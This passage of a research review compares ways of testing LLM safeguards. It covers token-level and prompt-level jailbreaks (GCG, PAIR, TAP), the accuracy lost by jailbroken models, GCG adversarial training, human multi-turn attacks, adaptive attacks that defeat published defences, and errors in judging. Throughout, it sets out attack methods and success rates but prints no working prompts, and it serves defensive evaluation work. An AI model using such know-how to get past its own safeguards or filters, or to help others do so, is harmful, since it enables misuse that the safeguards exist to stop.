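| A fake safety assessment at the start of the model's reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both messages and the opening of the reply |

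Every attack scored at least 98% in every subject area. The public jailbreak was the quickest because somebody had already written it for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media. The hacking group in Google's 2025 report attempted the same approach, with less success. The invented authorisation resembles the personas of 2026.

If a service lets users write the beginning of the reply, as in the third attack, an attacker can type the agreeing opening that a GCG suffix is meant to produce. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can do this too, which is another reason a real attacker would seldom need a suffix there.

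*Security Stress Test* has some limits as evidence about amateurs. FAR.AI describes the attackers as low-skill because the methods need no expertise in machine learning, but its own researchers carried out the attacks. A beginner could probably copy the first attack just as quickly, but might take longer to invent the second or third. The account also omits the number of requests and how the researchers judged the answers. The success rates are so close to 100% that even if a stricter judge lowered them considerably, the model could still be easy to misuse.

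Access to models is less of an obstacle for groups that automate or pool accounts than for a lone user with one account. The May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a group that tried to use a public script to open premium AI accounts automatically, including the human-verification steps. Another group used software that pools accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A third sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that attackers also steal access to paid AI services. Groups like these could easily make the tens of target calls that PAIR needs against a weak model, and closing one account would barely slow them down. Money isn't much of a barrier either for models that cost under $300 to jailbreak.

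### Whether the answer is any use

An attack that gets past a refusal can still produce a bad answer. It is hard to measure how bad, because judging a set of weapon instructions takes expertise, and nobody knows how well the same model would have answered without its safety training. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) solved both problems by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. The researchers told or trained versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse questions about mathematics or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's own safety training. The baseline was a version of the problems about unicorns and potions.

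They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. Let $U_0$ be the share of questions the model answers correctly before anyone makes it refuse, and let $U_J$ be the share of correct answers among the replies in which a jailbreak got it to answer. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of accuracy lost:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{U_0 - U_J}{U_0}$$

The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. PAIR cut its accuracy on these problems by as much as 91%, which would leave about 8% correct. On the hardest competition problems, PAIR cut the model's accuracy by more than 80% and TAP by more than 40%. Claude lost up to 26% of its accuracy, although PAIR and TAP each got it to answer over 99% of the time.

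Among the other attacks, adding an instruction that cancelled the order to refuse had no effect on accuracy, and retraining the models to answer again had little effect. Teaching the models to refuse therefore had not damaged their knowledge.

PAIR and TAP can lose accuracy because the attacker model can change the question when it rewrites the prompt. It might leave out a number, or turn a request for exact instructions into a request for a scene in a novel where vague instructions will do. The target then gives a reasonable answer to a different question. A suffix leaves the request unchanged. Nikolić and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the school maths problems, GCG and TAP had similar success rates but very different losses in accuracy, and PAIR and TAP had the largest losses.

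But changes to the question can't explain all of the jailbreak tax. Nikolić and colleagues told TAP's attacker model to keep the core information in the question, and the tax was still high. They also describe a jailbreak that put 100 example answers before a question about a smuggler's pay. The model didn't refuse, but it applied the pay rises wrongly and answered 7 kilograms instead of the correct 20. The text around a request can apparently make the model's answer less accurate even when the request itself is intact.

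Zhu and colleagues' newer results help separate these effects. They applied each of their 28 jailbreaks to five sets of harmless biology questions and gave them to Claude models. GCG's tax was near zero on every model. The number of tokens a jailbreak added predicted its tax well, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but perplexity predicted nothing once they controlled for length. A garbled suffix therefore seems to do little harm to the answer because it is short and the model can ignore it.

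That explanation also makes the GCG result less impressive. A model that ignores a suffix will answer harmless questions and refuse harmful ones as it normally would. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy separately from whether a jailbreak worked, and most of their jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. A low jailbreak tax also doesn't guarantee a useful answer to a harmful request, because the tax leaves out replies that never reach an answer. It would therefore miss many of the incomplete and off-topic replies that *AdvPrefix* found with GCG.

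What an attacker gains depends on both the success rate and the tax. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly. An attack that gets an answer to 90% of requests with a tax of 90% gives the attacker a correct answer about 8% of the time. An attack that works on only 30% of requests but has no tax gives a correct answer 27% of the time. The first attack would look three times as strong in a table of success rates. Its wrong answers could also harm the attacker more than a refusal would, since someone who needs to ask for dangerous instructions usually can't tell which ones are wrong.

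The two studies disagree about whether the tax falls as models improve. Nikolić and colleagues found it about as high on a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as on one with 8 billion. Zhu and colleagues found that the average tax fell from 33.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% on the much stronger Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the jailbroken Opus model averaged 87.3%, compared with 64.6% for Haiku without a jailbreak.

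The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested disguised the question in a cipher, and more capable models are better at decoding ciphers. They did not test PAIR or TAP. If those attacks lose accuracy because the attacker model omits part of the question, a more capable target can't recover what is missing. A better attacker model might keep it in, but neither study tested that.

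How much ability a model loses under a jailbreak therefore depends more on whether the attack rewrites the request or adds text around it than on whether the attack is prompt-level or token-level. The readable jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test add the same text around any request, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding under them. These were also the attacks closest to known misuse. PAIR's tactics resemble those of real misusers, but its results may give a misleading idea of the help they would get.

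All these figures come from question-and-answer tests. Zhu and colleagues also ran nine jailbreaks on an AI agent doing open-ended biology research, and its score fell by 40% on average. BPJ, which had barely lowered scores on ordinary questions, lowered them much more here. The researchers attribute this to how they adapted it and consider the whole experiment preliminary. How jailbreaks affect agents matters more than it did, because attackers are increasingly using groups of autonomous agents, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

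### The case for tests that no criminal would run

Attackers change their methods, so a test modelled on last year's misuse will be out of date. They went from pasting in public prompts to directing agents in less than two years. They also copy each other. Finding a jailbreak may take skill, but using the DeepSeek jailbreak took 15 minutes. The danger to a model therefore depends on the most skilled person willing to publish an attack, and a test that imitates the average attacker would underestimate that danger.

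This argument is strongest for open-weight models. A company that runs its own service can block a new jailbreak when it appears, but as FAR.AI notes, nobody can recall or patch copies already downloaded. The test before release therefore has to cover any jailbreak that someone might discover for as long as people use the model. A worst-case search is a better guide to those jailbreaks than a record of what criminals have done so far.

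Unrealistic attacks can also show how robust a safeguard is. When a model complies with a role-play prompt, its developer can argue that the model misjudged an ambiguous request. A GCG suffix doesn't make the request ambiguous. If adding 20 meaningless tokens is enough to make the model comply, its refusal did not depend on a reliable understanding of the request.

A tester can also remove the safeguard altogether to see what the model can do without it. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* does this with Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, testing their knowledge of dangerous chemistry. The larger models answered more questions correctly, so breaking the same safeguard would matter more on a larger model. The paper also calls for a standard set of strong attacks that everyone can run, because a similar set for image-recognition models, AutoAttack, spurred progress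 on defences.

Some researchers value attacks mainly for what they teach. In a set of slides, Carlini (2021), who later co-wrote the paper that introduced GCG, urged colleagues to attack real systems, but he also wrote that he cared less about whether a defence was robust than that "we learn something new". By that standard GCG has been valuable even if no criminal ever uses it, because researchers needed suffixes to study how they suppress refusal.

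The main objection is that a strong enough search breaks almost any model, so testers learn little about the risk from a failure alone. A model that a copied prompt can break would be classed with one that only a specialist team can break. Testers can avoid this by reporting how much effort and access the attack took, as FAR.AI did, and by trying the easy attacks first. There was little point in running GCG on DeepSeek-V4-Pro to find out whether its safeguards were weak. Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, blocked most of the jailbreaks other than BPJ in Zhu and colleagues' collection almost every time, although one that posed as a government biosecurity drill got 84% of its prompts through on two of the three models. BPJ did better still and reduced the model's accuracy less, so a tester who replayed only the other jailbreaks would have overestimated the defence.

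## Why a model can pass one kind of test and fail the other

Training a model to resist one kind of attack can leave it almost as vulnerable to the other as before. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides a clear example. It compared 18 attacks on 33 models, including a model that the researchers had trained to withstand GCG.

### A model trained against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues' method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse. A single GCG search took about 20 minutes, too slow to repeat at every training step, so they kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved them gradually. At each training step, they picked eight prompts, updated them with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then adjusted the model's weights to make those prompts fail.

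Let $x$ be an attack prompt, $t$ the agreeing opening that GCG aims for and $t_{\text{ref}}$ a standard refusal. The training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(t \mid x)\bigr) \;-\; \log p(t_{\text{ref}} \mid x) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{chat}}$$

The first term directly opposes GCG's objective. It is about 2.3 when the model has a 90% chance of producing the opening and about 0.01 when the chance is 1%. The second term makes a refusal more likely. The third is ordinary training on conversations, which keeps the model useful.

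The table shows success rates on 400 text requests. Zephyr 7B comes from the same base model as the R2D2 model but lacks the defence. Meta trained Llama 2 in several rounds against attacks written by people.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
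| Human-written templates | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Plain request | about 65% | 14.2% | 0.8% |

R2D2 nearly stopped the token-level attacks but barely reduced TAP's success. The contrast was even sharper on the 200 requests without accompanying text, where GCG never succeeded and TAP succeeded on 76.5%.

A tester who used only GCG would conclude that R2D2 was about six times as robust as Llama 2, while one who used only PAIR would conclude that Llama 2 was about five times as robust as R2D2.

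Mazeika and colleagues observe that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike the one used in its training, and they suggest training on several different attacks. The loss function helps explain the difference, because it trains the model to avoid starting its response in a particular way after a particular kind of text, whereas PAIR and TAP use other text and can succeed however the response starts.

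Human-written templates are readable, yet they did no better against R2D2 than plain requests, so readability doesn't fully explain which attacks R2D2 stops. These templates contain the harmful request word for word, as GCG's prompts do, while PAIR and TAP rewrite it. R2D2 may therefore have taught the model to recognise a plainly stated harmful request whatever text surrounds it.

The low GCG score also reflects the limits of the search. GCG could not reach a low loss against R2D2, but it was optimizing for the same kind of response opening that the training had suppressed. *AdvPrefix* found that new target openings made GCG far more successful on Llama 3, and a similar change might help against R2D2.

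The opposite pattern in Llama 2 is less certain. Boreiko and colleagues also found that GCG succeeded far more often than PAIR on this model, but Chao and colleagues found a much smaller difference, as did Chu and colleagues.

### People against defences that stop programs

A model can also resist both GCG and PAIR and still fail when a person attacks it. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested four defences built on a small Llama 3 model. They left out defences, such as R2D2, trained against one particular attack. Experienced testers attacked through an ordinary chat window, without access to the model's weights, and each had up to 30 minutes per request.

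These are the attack success rates against the three open-source defences on 240 requests. The "any automated attack" column counts a success if at least one of six attacks, including GCG and PAIR, worked.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Any automated attack | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR, which disrupts internal states linked to harmful answers | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT, which trains the model against disturbances to its internal states | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
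| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 35.0% | 29.6% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

On RR and LAT, the results of both the token-level and prompt-level programs misleadingly suggested that the model was fairly safe. The main difference between the programs and the testers was probably that the testers could hold a conversation. About 92% of the testers' successful jailbreaks took more than one message, while all six programs sent only one.

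The testers also learned how each defence behaved. RR produced gibberish when certain words came up, so they used other terms. LAT resisted a trick that had worked well on another defence, so they switched tactics. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average.

The ranking of the defences also differed between human and automated attacks. In its developers' own paper, automated attacks had a 0% success rate against the fourth defence, a closed model called CYGNET, which made it look safer than RR. Human attackers broke CYGNET on 70.4% of requests, compared with 51.7% for RR. The automated figures for CYGNET come from a different test setup, so this reversal is only suggestive.

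Li and colleagues warn against concluding that people are simply better attackers. Up to three people could work on a request, and they could vary how randomly the model chose its words, while the attack programs ran with standard settings. But the reviewers checked the human jailbreaks more strictly, which probably lowered the human figures.

The comparison also predates automated attackers that could hold long conversations well. Crescendo's code was not yet available, and the reasoning models that Hagendorff and colleagues later used as attackers did not exist. Some of the advantage human attackers had in 2024 therefore came from their ability to hold a conversation, which programs can now do too.

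### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most researchers test defences too gently, by replaying old attacks or running a standard program such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods chosen and tuned for each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

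They used four kinds of attack:

| Attack | How it finds a prompt | Defences attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG swaps tokens | 1 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model writes prompts and learns from their scores | 4 | 98% and 100% on the two jailbreak defences |
| Search | Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly revises the most promising prompts | 8 | 71% on the strongest filter, about 90% or more on most others |
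| People | More than 500 contestants compete for $20,000 in prizes | The same 8 | At least one success in every scenario |

In the reinforcement-learning attack, a model without safety training wrote a prompt, saw the defended system's response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It repeated this in 32 sessions per request, and its weights changed to favour prompts that scored well. It also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. For the jailbreak defences, the score depended partly on how likely the target was to produce a chosen harmful text, so the attack combined a token-level objective like GCG's with a search through readable prompts.

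In the only direct comparison, which covered 29 scenarios, human contestants together broke all 29, while the search attack broke 69% within 800 queries per scenario. But the human result counts a scenario as broken if any contestant succeeded. Of the three contestants who tried every scenario, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search also had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would improve its results considerably.

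All 29 scenarios involved prompt injection, as did ten of the 12 defences, so the study does not directly compare people with GCG at jailbreaking. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, was the only defence tested against both GCG and the trained attacker model. The two attacks had almost equal success rates, at 96% and 98%. GCG can therefore be effective when it runs directly against the defended model, although Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable and recommend searching through readable text.

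A low GCG score may be weak evidence that a model can resist other attacks. When Li and colleagues tested RR, which belongs to a family of defences called circuit breakers, GCG succeeded on 2.9% of requests, PAIR on 5.4% and people on 51.7%. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded on 100% against circuit breakers. The tests differed in other ways, but differences in judging or in the choice of requests are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

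Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed against both strong prompt-level and strong token-level attacks. A fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against it. Nasr and colleagues' search raised the rate to 96% using readable text, and the best optimisers in *Claudini* also broke the model using token sequences, although on a different task. Of these attacks, only the old, fixed set mostly failed, so an attack's ability to adapt to its target may matter more than whether people can read it.

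A low GCG score therefore shows only that one search failed with one objective and one budget. Other searches may succeed, and a person may find a working attack within half an hour. A high score is stronger evidence if the responses really are harmful, because one effective attack is enough to show a weakness.

This standard is deliberately severe, since Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and do not measure how hard each defence is to break. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. A success rate above 90% under these conditions is good evidence that a determined expert could get through, but it does not reliably indicate how often an ordinary misuser would.

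### When the scoring creates the gap

Two attacks sometimes appear to differ because researchers counted their successes differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two success rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

They illustrate the first condition with an earlier comparison between GCG and a method that only changes the settings a model uses to choose its words. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for the other method. But GCG had one response per request, while the other method generated 392 and used a classifier to pick the most promising. If a single response has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful response in $K$ independent attempts is

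$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, a model that complies only once in a hundred attempts would fail under this rule 98% of the time.

Repeating a plain request can work almost as well as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a setting that made its word choice very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had tested on this model reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies did not use identical judges, but a new jailbreak should clearly beat repeated plain requests before researchers credit its success to the technique.

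The 2023 comparison of PAIR and GCG has a similar problem. PAIR may have led on Vicuna partly because it had many attempts per request, while GCG had only one finished suffix. Liao and Sun got much higher results for GCG by testing every suffix in a search, which is consistent with this explanation.

The second condition can fail because of the requests themselves. Chu and colleagues included ten requests about political activities and reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They judged two clearly acceptable and seven borderline. A high success rate on such requests may mean that the model is behaving as its developer intended.

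Judges are another source of error. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real jailbreaks that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as jailbreaks. The expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, those rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so the measured success rate is 60%. The measured success rates differ by 14 points even though the models are equally vulnerable.

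The same thing could happen with two attacks on one model. Garbled suffixes may lead a model to produce odd, off-topic text that a judge mistakes for compliance, which would inflate GCG's score. A tester who has people label a sample of responses from each attack can estimate the error rates and correct for them:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

In the example, this gives 50% for both models. It works poorly when TPR and FPR are close, because small errors in either then have a large effect on the result.

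Judges can differ far more than in this example. In a June 2026 comparison on 596 HarmBench responses labelled by people, three general-purpose chat models used as judges correctly flagged between 6% and 65% of the jailbreaks. A classifier built for the task caught 97%, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was not a jailbreak. If half of a set of responses were jailbreaks, the weakest chat model would count about 3% of the set as jailbreaks and the strongest about 33%, excluding false alarms.

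Like the models they judge, automatic judges can pass a test with readable attacks and fail one with optimised tokens, or the reverse. Adding harmless-looking text around a harmful response changed the verdicts of the chat models used as judges in 57% to 100% of cases, but changed the classifier's in at most 6.7%. However, a GCG attack that optimised tokens using the classifier's weights changed its verdict on 21 of 30 responses.

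A judge may also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if ten judgements in a row were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single judgement, and PAIR's fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the researchers removed the randomness from the judge, so the inconsistency was in the judge's verdicts, not the target model's behaviour. The paper's summary, however, gives a drop of up to 30 points and attributes it to jailbreaks that don't work consistently.

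Requiring ten verdicts in a row is also strict, because a response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time would pass only 35% of the time. The order of the attacks stayed the same (PAIR, then TAP, then Best-of-N), so the choice of rule affects the estimated success rates of these attacks more than their ranking. The test used only ten requests per run and included no gradient attack, so it can't show whether GCG's results are more or less stable than PAIR's.

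Mazeika and colleagues found that varying the number of tokens the target model could generate changed success rates by up to 30% when the judge only checked for standard phrases. HarmBench therefore fixes that number at 512 for every attack.

### What developers and testers report in 2026

Most tests of leading closed models now use readable attacks or black-box searches. Outsiders can't run GCG on these models, and a company's safeguards often include filters that a search on the weights alone wouldn't test.

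*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. The researchers used a tool that directs an attacker model against a target. Three models then rejudged every apparent success by majority vote. Both targets resisted most attacks, but the researchers conclude that overall averages understate the remaining weaknesses. Rejudging addresses some of the scoring problems, though the three judges can still make the same mistakes.

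Figures for a single attack are harder to interpret. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique, the one that had prompted US export controls, "in over 99% of cases". Like R2D2's score under GCG, this figure measures success against an attack that the developer already knew about.

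GPT-5.6's strong results against GPT-Red need the same caution, because OpenAI trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red produces far more varied attacks than GCG, so the training may generalise better than R2D2's did. Still, the best check would be to test the model against an attacker that wasn't used in its training.

A test's result can also depend on which version of a product the tester attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of one model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Fable has strong protections for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. An attack on Fable may fail because of these protections, so its failure is weak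 evidence about Mythos.

Developers and attackers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with partner organisations. A shared scale could make reports more informative, since an attack success rate gives the same weight to a trivial lapse and a complete failure of the safeguards. But outside testers would need to apply the scale too, because a developer has an interest in how jailbreaks of its own models are rated.

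The UK AI Security Institute avoids part of this problem by reporting how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. A large rise in that time from one test to the next shows progress, even if the success rate is 100% in both. But the time also depends on the testers, and a skilled person who has already broken one model may break the next one faster.

### Matching the test to the purpose

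A comparison of two releases needs the same requests, number of attempts and judge for both. Fixed attacks make the comparison repeatable, but the newer model may have learned to refuse them. An adaptive attack on each release can reveal whether the improvement extends beyond those fixed attacks.

The most informative test of a filter uses an attacker who knows about it and tries to get past it. Replaying garbled suffixes would make a perplexity filter look excellent, even though readable prompts often pass it. The test should also include ordinary messages. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, adding one filter cut the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, and the search attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

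An estimate of misuse risk should begin with methods that misusers are known to try, such as copied prompts and cover stories, and then extend to longer conversations. It should also account for how much effort the attacks take and how good the resulting answers are. If the model's weights will be open, testers should add a gradient search, since anyone can run one after the release. Panfilov and colleagues' proposal that defences should have to survive automated adaptive attacks fits open-weight models best.

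| Purpose | Most informative test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing releases | Identical readable and optimised attacks on both models, with equal attempts and a checked judge, plus an adaptive attack on each | Attacks that nobody has invented yet, and how useful the harmful answers are |
| Testing a filter | Adaptive attacks of both kinds on the whole system, together with ordinary messages | How the model would behave without the filter, and whether the company would notice and suspend the attacker |
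| Estimating misuse risk | Readable attacks by people and attacker models over several messages, with a record of time, cost and answer quality | Optimised attacks that an expert might later publish for others to copy |
| Probing open weights | Gradient searches with several target openings, plus adaptive readable attacks | Retraining the model or removing its refusal direction, which may be easier than any jailbreak |
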